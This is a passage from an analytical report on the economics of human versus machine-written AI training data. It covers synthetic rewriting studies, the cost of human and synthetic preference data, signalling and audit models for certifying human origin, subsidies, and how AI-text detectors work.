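Old web pages also compete with certified new ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a pretraining corpus that comes mostly from 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to late 2024. Most of these predate ChatGPT, and anyone can download them for free. Visokay and colleagues counted 112.7 billion page captures in the archive with at least 500 characters of text, though many are repeats of the same page. A publisher will therefore struggle to charge much for an ordinary page just because a person wrote it.

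Existing filters remove much of the worst machine text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. When the researchers reproduced the filters behind FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, 3% of the archived maze pages passed. They then searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one maze page. They conclude that developers also need to check whether content is correct or where it came from. One page of nonsense hardly justifies the expense of those checks, but fluent text with plausible errors might, because filters based on style are likely to let it through.

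*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that filtering of any kind will matter less as training runs grow. But it projects that training on unfiltered Common Crawl may take up to about 10³⁰ operations to overtake training on the filtered versions it tested, far more than any training run so far has used. The pages it used also date from before 2023, when there was little machine-generated text to remove.

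### Rewriting human text on purpose

Developers also produce their own machine-written text for pretraining, mostly by having a model rewrite web pages. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) says the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 reported using such rewrites heavily or gaining from them. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the method's success, but independent studies also find gains.

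*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on web text alone, on synthetic text alone, and on mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic. The researchers started from unfiltered web text and used a 7-billion-parameter model to produce three kinds of synthetic data: cleaned-up prose in the style of Wikipedia, question-and-answer versions of web pages, and new "textbooks" based on keywords. They trained about 600 models for the main comparison and more than 1,000 in all. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

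Training on rewrites alone did no better than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone did clearly worse. At the larger data budgets, a model trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than one trained on web text alone. A mix with two-thirds rewrites worked about as well, but one with two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rewrites settled near 30%.

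These results partly contradict the idea that any synthetic data must harm a model. But Kang and colleagues studied a single round of training, so they didn't test whether harm builds up over generations. They also used unfiltered web text as their baseline, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up messy pages, which a good filter could partly do without a rewriter.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, add the cost of producing the rewrites. If a model has *N* parameters and trains on *D* tokens, a share *R* of which are rewrites from a model with *N*ᵣ parameters, the total number of operations is about

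*C* = 6*ND* + 4*N*ᵣ*RD*

The first term is the compute for training and the second is the compute for rewriting. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and 32% rewrites, rewriting adds about 36% to the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model, but less than 2% for a 22-billion-parameter one. This is one reason the best share of rewrites grows with the compute budget. For general web text, that share rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest.

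The 22-billion-parameter model trained on 32% rewrites had a 7% lower prediction error than one trained on natural text alone. It also predicted text better than the model that produced the rewrites on 10 of 16 web sources, after about a tenth as much training. For mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites was 100%. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model had learned these subjects from better sources than the web pages it was rewriting. Much of that gain may therefore be knowledge passed from the rewriting model to the new one.

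A second experiment largely removed this advantage. Each rewriter was the same size as the model trained on its rewrites and was trained on the same 5 billion tokens, apart from brief training in following rewriting instructions. Training on rewrites still worked better than repeating the human text at every model size. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13% to 71% as the training budget grew.

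### How many human words a rewrite replaces

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested how far rewriting can make up for a shortage of human text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing. With 32 rewrites of each document, the model did as well as one with 1.48 times as much human text, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to help much. When they instead inserted machine-written reasoning between the parts of each document, the factor rose to 1.80 and showed less sign of levelling off.

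The 1.48 implies a rough price. The rewrites replaced 96 million tokens of new human text, or about 72 million words, and took about 6.5 billion input tokens and 3.7 billion output tokens to produce. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses July 2026 rates for a model of the same size. At those rates, the rewrites cost around $620, or about $9 per million human words replaced, excluding the extra training. A million new human words cost about $30,000 at the median wage of American data workers. Extra human text of the same ordinary kind is therefore worth very little to a buyer until the gains from rewriting its existing text level off, after which it needs new text.

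Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, found larger gains with a rewriter that learns as it works. They reward it for good prose, faithfulness to the source, and text that the model in training has not yet absorbed. With about a tenth of the human text ideal for the model's size, the method gave 3.4 to 5.2 times as much effective data as simply repeating the text. They conclude that developers underuse human text and have not exhausted it.

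These factors aren't directly comparable with the 1.48. Yu and Xiong measured accuracy on nine sets of test questions, and their rewriter turns some documents into questions and answers, which may help on tests in that format. Kim and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary web pages and compared their results with a carefully tuned baseline.

### What the human source still supplies

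Rewriting depends on source text. Yu and Xiong's rewards discourage the rewriter from adding information, so the facts have to come from the source. Kim and colleagues train on the original documents as well as the rewrites. Kang and colleagues found that web text had a wider vocabulary than its synthetic versions, including words that were common in the test texts but rare or missing in the synthetic data. Web text alone was not the best training data, but its wider vocabulary helps explain why mixtures of the two did well.

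*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model loses without original web text. The study trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on web pages rewritten in four formats, alone or mixed half and half with original pages. The mixture had a higher average score over 12 tests in every format, by 14.3 to 12.3 for step-by-step tutorials but only 15.3 to 15.2 for mathematics problems. Original text helped most on tests of common sense and everyday language. In another experiment, any synthetic share from 10% to 90% beat a strong web corpus, and shares of 60% to 80% did best.

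Variety in rewritten text may matter more than tidiness. One rewriting model followed its instructions so rigidly that 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:". Another left many solutions incomplete but wrote in more varied ways, and models learned more from its output. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of processor time, which would cost around $44,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. A buyer whose data lacks variety can therefore try several cheap rewriting models before paying people for new text.

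DatologyAI found that training on machine-written continuations of web documents was little better than repeating the documents. It also found that a model trained up to 7.7 times faster on its own selected and varied rewrites than on a lightly filtered web corpus. Better source documents produced better rewrites.

The success of rewrites that developers order is therefore weak evidence about the machine text that a crawler happens to collect. A developer who orders rewrites chooses the source, the instructions and the proportion, and can go back to the original if the result is bad. The developer can do none of this with an unlabelled page from a content farm, which may have no human source at all. No one seems to have compared, at full scale, a model trained on the 2026 web with one trained on the same web without its machine text.

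Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023, partly to keep machine text out of their "natural" data. If a developer's source pages are already machine-written, the rewriter produces machine versions of machine text. Provenance therefore still has some value for developers who plan to train mostly on rewrites, but they may need it only for the source documents, which they can reuse many times.

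### Human and synthetic preferences for the same money

In post-training, people's judgments compete directly with models' judgments. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two at equal cost. Earlier comparisons usually used the same number of examples of each, which hides the main advantage of synthetic data, its lower cost per example.

The study trained three open base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), each on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. The human data came from four existing collections published between about 2020 and 2025. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations and pairs of answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged each pair 32 times. The majority vote decided which answer counted as preferred.

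Training had two steps. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers. It then learned from the comparisons through direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer *w* relative to the rejected answer *l*. If *π* is the probability under the model in training and *π*₀ the probability under the model at the start of this step, the method minimises

−log *σ*(*β*[log(*π*(*w*)/*π*₀(*w*)) − log(*π*(*l*)/*π*₀(*l*))])

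The function *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Swapping *w* and *l* reverses what the model learns, so a careless judgment that swaps them makes the model worse.

In their accounting, a human pair cost $1.30, while a synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Nearly all of the synthetic cost was judging, which came to $1,053 for helpfulness, compared with $16 for writing the conversations. Using one vote per helpfulness pair instead of 32 would have cut the price to about a twentieth of a cent, probably with noisier labels.

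The budgets for both kinds of data were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. Human data also had a $13,000 budget, enough for 10,000 pairs. Another AI model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers to 2,048 prompts. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, results levelled off or got worse. For Olmo, the win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human data improved helpfulness little at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, the best human collection beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

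On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, with a win rate of 41%. The first $300 of human data reduced this to 20%, and it took about $7,800 to recover. Even $15,600 of human data raised it only to 53%, less than synthetic data achieved for a few hundred dollars.

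With a $13,000 budget, mixing human and synthetic data never produced a better average result than the better of the two alone, and sometimes produced a worse one than either. However, the mixtures were split by budget, not by number of examples, so even with 95% of the money spent on people, the helpfulness data contained more than six synthetic pairs for each human one. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a small number of human judgments, aimed at cases where the AI judge is weak, would improve synthetic data.

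The four human collections also differed greatly in quality. The worst for helpfulness, Stanford's SHP, made every model less helpful than it was before training. It infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and those votes also reward jokes and early posting. SHP is also the only helpfulness collection in which people wrote the answers as well as judging them. In the best collection, HelpSteer3, raters followed written guidelines to compare assistant-style answers, but a certificate of human origin would not have distinguished it from SHP.

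### How far the comparison reaches

Using an AI judge may have favoured synthetic data, since AI models may share preferences that people don't. To check this, Banerjee and colleagues had two of their own team each label 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. The margin of error with 50 comparisons is about 12 percentage points, so the check rules out a very bad judge but could miss a moderate bias.

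The synthetic data came from one small generator and one judge. A leading developer's much better models could raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, though better human data could also improve the results from human data. The price of $1.30 per pair comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, and Banerjee and colleagues varied it only between $1.00 and $1.60. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs five minutes for a comparison, a pair costs over $8, and 10,000 pairs cost more than $83,000.

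If a developer is satisfied with the best performance it can get from synthetic data, and can reach it for $400, it should pay no more than $400 for 10,000 human pairs that do equally well. That is 4 cents a pair, well below what most raters would accept. At $1.30 a pair, the human data costs $13,000, so any further improvement it brings has to be worth about $12,600. A student can't afford that, but a company with millions of users could easily earn it back from a slightly better assistant. Cost per pair therefore matters most to small buyers. A large lab mainly needs to know whether human judgments still improve its model once it has the best synthetic data available, and it can't learn that from an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter generator. If a rater secretly submits a chatbot's judgment, the lab pays $1.30 for something it could have produced for a cent or two.

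Win rates also don't measure effects on a model's values and behaviour, so human judgments may be worth more than this experiment could detect.

### Where the value lies in each good

None of these experiments tests commissioned expert work, but the same reasoning applies. A correct machine-written solution is a close substitute for a human one when software can check it, as it can for much code and many mathematics problems. In areas such as legal strategy, where answers are hard to check, a model's answer may repeat the mistakes the buyer wants to correct. A lawyer working independently also makes mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones. The buyer pays for that independence as well as for skill, and loses it if the lawyer asks a chatbot.

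A model may be able to write test questions that experts then check. Human origin matters more for the labels that define the right answers, especially when the test is meant to measure agreement with people.

| Good | What human origin itself adds | What skill, novelty or accuracy adds | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived text | Variety, rare cases and everyday language; an early date already shows the origin | Coverage of useful subjects, good writing | Other old text, plus rewrites of it |
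| Newly licensed text | The same variety, worth more as machine text approaches half of new pages | New facts, reported early and correctly | Accurate machine-written reports; rewrites of old text for everything except news |
| Commissioned expert work | Mistakes independent of the model's own, mainly where no cheap check exists | Most of the price: correct solutions to problems the model fails | Machine solutions that pass a check |
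| Preference judgments | Direct evidence of what people prefer; in Banerjee and colleagues' test, a gain on helpfulness for two of three models and none on summaries | Careful raters, clear guidelines, answers in the right format | An AI judge, at 1 to 2 cents a pair |
| Test items | An independent standard where people's judgment defines the right answer | Questions that are new, secret and correct | Machine-written questions that experts check |

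## When a certificate can command a price

A developer may be unable to buy human judgments even when it values them at more than they cost to produce. If it can't tell them from machine-made ones, it will pay only what the two are worth on average, which may be too little for the people who do the work to accept.

### How fakes drive out honest work

Akerlof (1970) explained this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"*, taking used cars as his example. Owners know whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who withdraw. The average quality of the remaining cars then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality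 below *p* will sell. The average quality of those cars is *p*/2, so a buyer would pay only ¾*p* for one. No car sells at any price, although a sale of any of them could benefit both sides.

The same can happen with data. Suppose 100 people sell preference judgments that are worth $2 each to a developer. Each judgment costs its seller $1.00, $1.20, $1.40 or $1.60 to produce, with 25 people at each level. Another 35 sellers copy their judgments from a chatbot, which makes them almost worthless to a developer that has its own chatbot. The developer expects 100 of every 135 judgments to be human, so it offers $1.48. The people with costs of $1.60 leave, and the offer falls to $1.36. Those with costs of $1.40 leave next, the offer falls to $1.18, and those with costs of $1.20 leave too. The offer then falls to 83 cents, which doesn't cover the $1.00 cost of the last 25 honest sellers. With 25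 cheats instead of 35, the developer would have offered $1.60 and everyone would have stayed.

Once the developer stops buying, fraud no longer costs it anything directly, but the developer and the sellers lose the gain from honest trade. Each round of 100 honest judgments would have been worth $70 more than it cost to produce. Akerlof counts this lost business, as well as cheated buyers' losses, as a cost of dishonesty. The example understates the risk of fraud because it fixes the number of cheats. A copied judgment costs about a cent to produce, so any price above that will attract more cheats.

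Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies, but they work less well for data than for cars. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but a buyer can claim on it only after finding out that the seller lied. Customers can punish a brand that disappoints them, but not if they never learn that a chatbot did the work. A licence, like the credentials that data buyers already check, doesn't show who did the work.

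### A signal has to cost cheats more

A certificate can stop this decline only if cheats don't find it worth having. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when that is possible, using education as the signal. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and employers can observe only their education. A level *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't get *y*\* of education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones do if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any *y*\* between 1 and 2. The result is a separating equilibrium, in which employers find that education predicts productivity as they expected, so they have no reason to change the wages they offer.

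If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice, and a diploma would not distinguish one person from another. Similarly, a "human-made" badge that any seller can buy for 10 cents does not distinguish human-made data from other data.

Data sellers also differ from Spence's workers, who can't change how productive they are. A data seller can decide for each order whether to do the work or have a chatbot do it. The certificate therefore has to cost a cheat more than it costs an honest seller, by at least the amount the cheat saves by not doing the work.

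### Audits and fines

Audits can create this difference because a good check flags machine-made items more often than human ones. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The same assumption gives a simple model of label fraud:

- *h* is the cost of producing a human item, and *s* is the cost of a synthetic one;
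- *k* is the cost of the certificate per item, and *P* is the price of a certified item;
- *a* is the share of items that the certifier audits;
- *d* is the check's sensitivity, and *f* is its false-positive rate;
- *F* is the fine. When an audit flags an item, the seller forfeits *P* and also pays *F*.

The average profit per item is then

Honest seller: *P* − *h* − *k* − *af*(*P* + *F*)

Cheat: *P* − *s* − *k* − *ad*(*P* + *F*)

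Honest work pays at least as well as cheating when

*a*(*d* − *f*)(*P* + *F*) ≥ *h* − *s*

The left side is the certificate's extra cost to a cheat, and the right side is what the cheat saves. False positives weaken deterrence just as missed fakes do, because sellers who risk punishment even when they are honest have less reason to be honest.

Honest sellers also have to cover their costs, which include occasional false accusations. To keep those costs low, the certifier should make the expected penalty *a*(*P* + *F*) no larger than deterrence requires, which is (*h* − *s*)/(*d* − *f*). The lowest price at which honest sellers stay is therefore

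*P* = *h* + *k* + (*h* − *s*)*f*/(*d* − *f*)

The audit rate and the fine don't appear in this formula because only their combined effect matters. A certifier can audit less often and raise the fine without changing the price honest sellers need.

The table uses $1.30 for a human preference pair (the amount Banerjee and colleagues allowed), 1 cent for a synthetic pair, and 10 cents for a certificate. The accuracy figures are illustrative. The last column shows the share of items that the certifier must audit when the price is $2 and the fine is $3.

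| Check | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Lowest price | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 1% | $1.41 | 29% |
| Middling | 60% | 10% | $1.66 | 52% |
| Weak | 50% | 30% | $3.34 | Over 100%, so impossible |

Production and the certificate account for $1.40 of each price. The rest compensates honest sellers for false accusations. That compensation is about a cent with the accurate check but $1.94 with the weak one, more than the work itself costs.

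The lowest price that keeps honest sellers in the market while deterring fraud rises without limit as the false-positive rate *f* approaches the sensitivity *d*. When the two are equal, honest and fraudulent sellers are equally likely to be flagged, so no price can do both. If buyers cap what they will pay, the market fails before *f* reaches *d*. With a cap of $2, *f* must stay below about 32% of *d*.

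The surcharge for false accusations grows with the cost of the work. For a memo that takes a $400-an-hour lawyer one hour, it would be about $4.50 with the accurate check, $80 with the middling one and $600 with the weak one.

### What a dishonest seller can lose

If dismissal is the worst penalty, *F* is the profit that the contractor would have made on later work. At a price of $2, an honest seller makes about 59 cents an item with the accurate check, so a fine of $3 equals the profit on about five more items. A loss that small is realistic for a contractor who can quickly find another project, and the certifier then has to audit 29% of items. If the contractor expects to sell 500 more items, dismissal costs about $293, and auditing one item in 200 is enough. This is another reason for developers to prefer lasting relationships with a few suppliers. Deterrence weakens as a project nears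 its end, because the contractor has less future work to lose.

A contract could impose a larger fine instead. With a $50 fine, the accurate check needs to cover only 2.8% of items. But a single false accusation would then cost an honest contractor $52, the profit on nearly 90 items, and many people would refuse that risk even if false accusations were rare. Others couldn't pay the fine. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher punishment. If that is true of contractors, a certifier can't fully replace audits with larger fines.

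The certificate's price also has to cover the cost of audits. A reviewer paid $15 an hour, the median wage of American data workers, costs 25 cents a minute. If the reviewer spends one minute on each audited item and audits 29% of items, auditing uses about 7 of the certificate's 10 cents. Software is cheaper per item but may make more mistakes.

A certifier can get more out of a middling check by judging each seller on many items. Suppose it checks 20 items from each seller and penalises anyone with six or more flags. It would catch 99.8% of sellers whose items are all machine-made and wrongly accuse about 1% of honest ones. These figures assume that the check's mistakes are independent, but a detector that misreads an honest writer's style may flag that writer repeatedly. The method also works poorly against partial fraud, and would catch only about 28% of sellers who faked a quarter of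 their items.

False positives can change the data as well as its price. Honest writers who fear being wrongly flagged may avoid phrases they think look machine-made. The buyer then pays for less natural prose, which defeats part of the purpose of buying human text.

### Sellers who could never do the work

So far, the cheat has been someone who could have done the work honestly. A person who knows no chemistry can't write a chemist's solution and will compare cheating with selling nothing. To keep such impostors out, the certifier needs

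*ad*(*P* + *F*) ≥ *P* − *s* − *k*

At the lowest price honest sellers will accept, keeping impostors out requires the same expected penalty as before. Higher prices require a larger expected penalty, because the extra profit for honest sellers also attracts impostors. At a price of $2 and a fine of $3, the accurate check has to cover 42% of items instead of 29%, and the middling check 63% instead of 52%. With the weak check, auditing 76% of items would keep impostors out, but honest sellers would lose 53 cents an item and leave too.

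The fine also works only if impostors can't escape it by opening a new account. If a dismissed impostor can open one at no cost, *F* is zero. At a price of $2, the impostor then makes an average of 9 cents an item even if the accurate check covers every item, because the 10% of fakes it misses bring in more than all the fakes cost. No audit rate can make this unprofitable, so the certifier has to know who its sellers are or charge them to join.

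### What the buyer will pay

The most a buyer should pay for a certified item depends on how much of the certified data is human. Let *v* be the extra value of a human item over a synthetic one, and *q* the share of certified items that are human. A buyer that can make a synthetic item for *s* should pay at most *s* + *qv*. If *v* is $2, the price of $1.41 is justified only if at least 70% of the certified items are human, and $1.66 only if at least 82% are. A price of $3.34 would be too high even if all of them were human.

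Removing the fakes that audits catch raises purity only a little. If 20% of submitted items are machine-made and the accurate check covers 29% of all items, the check removes about a quarter of the fakes and raises the human share from 80% to 84%. Most of the benefit has to come from deterring sellers from cheating. If sellers don't know about the audits or don't believe in them, the buyer gets little for its money.

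The buyer can also purchase uncertified data. If a share *q*₀ of that data is human, even a perfect certificate adds at most (1 − *q*₀)*v*. Roughly 9% of American newspaper articles show detectable AI use, so certification could raise the value of an average article by at most about 9% of what human origin is worth, and by less if the buyer doesn't mind light AI assistance. The audit rate that deters cheating doesn't depend on how many cheats there are, so certifying an article costs as much in an honest industry as in a dishonest one. Certificates are most likely to command a price where fakes are common and human origin is valuable.

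Some buyers can judge sellers without a certificate. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who have some direct information about workers. Some good workers then skip the costly signal, and better-informed employers hire them at a profit. A large lab that watches its suppliers closely may resemble those employers. If such labs buy directly from the best sellers, demand for certificates will come mainly from smaller buyers, who have less money to support a certifier.

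Certified and uncertified claims can also coexist. Arguedas and Blanco (2025) model a market for environmentally friendly goods in which firms can sell a standard product, a genuine green one, a falsely advertised green one, or a certified green one. Sellers in a data market could similarly offer certified human work at one price and unverified work at a lower price, because buyers would account for the risk of fraud.

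### Does the premium protect itself?

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, give a shorter condition for separation:

*c*ᴬ > *π* > *c*ᴴ

A credible human label earns a premium *π*. Falsely claiming human origin costs an AI producer *c*ᴬ, and documenting a true claim costs a human producer *c*ᴴ. If *c*ᴴ < *π* < *c*ᴬ, honest producers want the label and AI producers don't.

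McGurk and Khachaturov take *c*ᴬ as given, which comes close to assuming that there are no fakes. They argue that the logic of the claim partly guarantees the condition, since an AI-made good can't acquire the human-made signal without making the claim false. But the buyer sees only the label, so a false label can earn the premium as long as nobody exposes it. In the audit model, a false claim costs *k* + *ad*(*P* + *F*). With the accurate check, 29% of items audited, a price of $2 and a fine of $3, this cost is about $1.40. The premium over a synthetic item is $1.99, so the condition fails.

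McGurk and Khachaturov recognise that better imitation lowers *c*ᴬ and conclude that verification has to keep pace. They also expect the premium to rise as AI output becomes more common. Together these trends make fraud cheaper and more profitable, so a growing premium is a reason to expect more fakes. Their condition also leaves out the cost of doing the work. A human producer who can document an item for 12 cents may have *π* > *c*ᴴ and still use a chatbot, because that saves another $1.29.

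### When AI helps produce the signal

Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, seem to reach a more hopeful result. Workers in their model produce output that signals their ability, and they can buy AI output that employers can't distinguish from their own. If workers can't resell output, a separating equilibrium always exists, even though nobody checks for AI use. The most able workers buy nothing, those in the middle add some AI output to their own, and the least able buy all of their output once AI is cheap enough. Employers can infer ability from the total each worker submits because more able workers submit more.

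This doesn't help a buyer of human data. An employer who correctly infers a worker's ability has learned what it wanted to know, even if the worker bought half the output, but a data buyer who receives the same output has paid for the machine text it was trying to avoid. The separation in this model also has a drawback for workers. Cheap AI output lets less able workers submit more, so the most able have to submit even more to stand out, and they may work harder than they did before AI. If AI output becomes nearly free, nobody gains from standing out, and effort collapses. Honest data sellers could face a similar escalation if buyers ask for drafts, then recordings, then live supervision as each kind of proof becomes easier to fake.

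Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, also considers a kind of evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Able applicants have a larger advantage in the trial than in a written application, so the easiest way for them to stand out is to use the trial first and add better writing only if the trial is too short. More capacity for trials can still leave employers knowing less, because the company that sells the AI assistance may respond by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, after which both kinds submit the same evidence. This response probably matters less for data sellers, because a chatbot's answer already costs so little that a change in its price barely affects what a cheat saves.

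### Paying for results without a detector

A buyer could also pay for results instead of relying on certificates. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform that can't tell whether its creators use AI. A creator can make an item by hand at a cost or take a random AI-generated one for free. AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others, and a scarce item earns more because fewer items compete for the same audience. The platform pays a fixed bonus for each item whose revenue passes a threshold, which encourages creators to work by hand where demand is high and AI supplies little.

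The scheme makes handmade work more common, but some AI content remains in every equilibrium. All creators would work by hand only if each handmade item earned more than the average AI item by at least the handmade item's production cost. This can't happen, because AI items come from the same range of content as handmade items and earn the same revenue and bonuses as handmade items of the same kind. If every handmade item earned more than the average AI item, every AI item would too, and they can't all earn more than their own average. An AI item that fills a gap also earns the bonus, so receiving it doesn't prove that a person made the item. Chaimanowong shows that the ideal version of the scheme would need the same information as an AI detector.

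The model assumes that creators have little control over what the AI produces. If a good prompt can direct the AI towards scarce content, people lose much of their advantage over it. Even so, a developer that wants pretraining text only to improve its AI model could reasonably pay for measured improvement, regardless of the text's source. Paying for improvement doesn't suit preference judgments meant to record what people think, since a chatbot's judgment may improve an AI model's scores without recording anyone's preference.

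### Private and social value

A certificate can make money without benefiting society. Suppose genuine judgments are worth $2 each, 5% of those on sale are worthless fakes, and that share won't grow. Without a certificate, buyers pay $1.90. If a certificate keeps out every fake, they pay $2, but an honest seller spends 10 cents on the certificate and loses about a cent to false accusations, which leaves about $1.89. Honest sellers would be slightly better off if the certificate didn't exist, but once it does, each of them has to buy it, because a seller without one looks like a cheat. Buyers gain nothing either, since in both cases they pay what the data is worth on average. Spence found the same in the job market, where signalling always hurts the less productive workers and can hurt the more productive ones too. Autor concludes more generally, in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market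 Signaling*, that a free market can produce too much information, because the information may be worth less to society than it costs to disclose.

The market can also provide too little certification. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge sellers by the average, most of the return from good quality goes to the whole group, so each seller has too little reason to offer good quality. The 5% example leaves this out because it holds the number of fakes fixed. If fraud would otherwise grow until honest sellers left, as in the example with 35 cheats, 10-cent certificates could save a market worth far more than they cost. A government or an industry body might then do better than sellers acting alone.

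A sale may also harm people who aren't party to it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, treat AI content as pollution that makes good work harder to find. Its producers ignore this harm, so if people are sensitive enough to the pollution, cheaper AI can reduce total welfare even as prices fall. Zhang and Zhang propose a tax on the volume of AI content. Buyers in their model can see quality, so they have no use for a certificate and sellers can't gain from false labels. A real tax would have to deal with producers who avoid it by calling their output human.

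### A subsidy for provenance

Lundström-Imanov (2026), in *The Economics of Model Collapse*, proposes subsidising human data and gives a formula for the best subsidy per unit:

*σ* = *D*/(2*κ*)

*D* measures how far the output of models trained on mixed data has drifted from human text (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). *κ* is the weight on the resulting loss, so society's loss from model collapse is *κD*. Under the formula, the recommended subsidy falls by half if this loss doubles, which is odd because a subsidy meant to prevent harm should normally rise with the harm.

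Lundström-Imanov only sketches the proofs, so it is hard to tell where the formula goes wrong, but one step of the derivation suggests that the best subsidy should rise with *κ*, whereas it falls in the published formula. In that step, a small increase in the subsidy reduces the loss from collapse at a rate of *κD*/(2*σ*). If each extra unit of subsidy costs society a constant 1, the best subsidy is *κD*/2. The published formula requires a marginal cost of *κ*² instead, which the paper does not justify. With *D* = 1 and the paper's value of 0.85 for *κ*, the published formula gives 0.59 and the alternative gives 0.43. If *κ* doubles, they give 0.29 and 0.85. The derivation also includes a loss from buyers' ignorance of provenance, which disappears from the final formula without explanation.

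In the paper's simulations, the subsidy reduces the machine-made share of data from 41% to 22%, and mandatory disclosure reduces it to 28% with about three-quarters of the welfare gain. Since the size of the subsidy comes from the doubtful formula, the simulations can't show that this size is the best. They also assume that anyone can detect provenance, and Lundström-Imanov leaves forged provenance to future work. Another result is that when only producers know the provenance of their data, no scheme based solely on what they reveal can always achieve the best outcome. Lundström-Imanov takes this as a reason for a flat subsidy on human data, but whoever pays it would still need to know which data is human.

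A subsidy can also make fraud harder to prevent. Suppose sellers get $2 for a certified item and the government adds 50 cents, which the seller forfeits if an audit flags the item. With the accurate check and a $3 fine, the certifier has to audit 48% of items to keep impostors out, up from 42% without the subsidy.

The case for a subsidy is probably strongest for text that its producers give away. A developer that commissions a chemist to write solutions to problems keeps much of the benefit and has its own reasons to pay for verification. A volunteer who writes a Wikipedia article benefits every developer that trains on it. But paying volunteers per article would give them a financial reason, which they currently lack, to pass off machine text as their own.

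## Telling human from machine text by reading it

The cheapest way to audit a seller is to run detection software over the finished text, which requires no drafts or recordings from the writer. The best detectors now make few mistakes on ordinary machine-written prose, but they do worse on text that someone has edited or disguised, which is what a careful cheat would submit. They also can't check data that contains no prose, such as a preference judgment made with a single click.

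### How detectors work

Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. Pangram Labs, which makes one of them, collects human documents and has language models write a counterpart to each, such as a review of the same film at a similar length. It then trains a model to give human documents low scores and machine-written ones high scores. After a first round, the company adds only increasingly difficult examples, according to the *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024). The software scores long documents in segments and combines the results. *Pangram 3.3* (2026), by Masrour, Spero and colleagues, describes a version that labels text human if it scores up to 0.25 and AI if it scores 0.75 or more, with two grades of AI assistance in between.

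A detector can learn accidental features of its training examples. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) examined DetectRL, a popular collection for training and testing detectors. They found that 94.7% of the texts from one model, an early version of Claude, began with a phrase such as "Here is", and that a detector trained on those texts relied heavily on such phrases. The detector would look accurate on similar test data, but a dishonest seller might evade it by deleting the opening phrase.

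Perplexity-based detectors don't need labelled examples. They measure how well a language model can predict each word from the words before it. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the word's surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits. Machine text usually has a low average surprise because models tend to choose likely words. But an odd prompt can produce unlikely words, so a chatbot's story about a beaver who studies astronomy may have a high average surprise if the detector's model isn't given the prompt.

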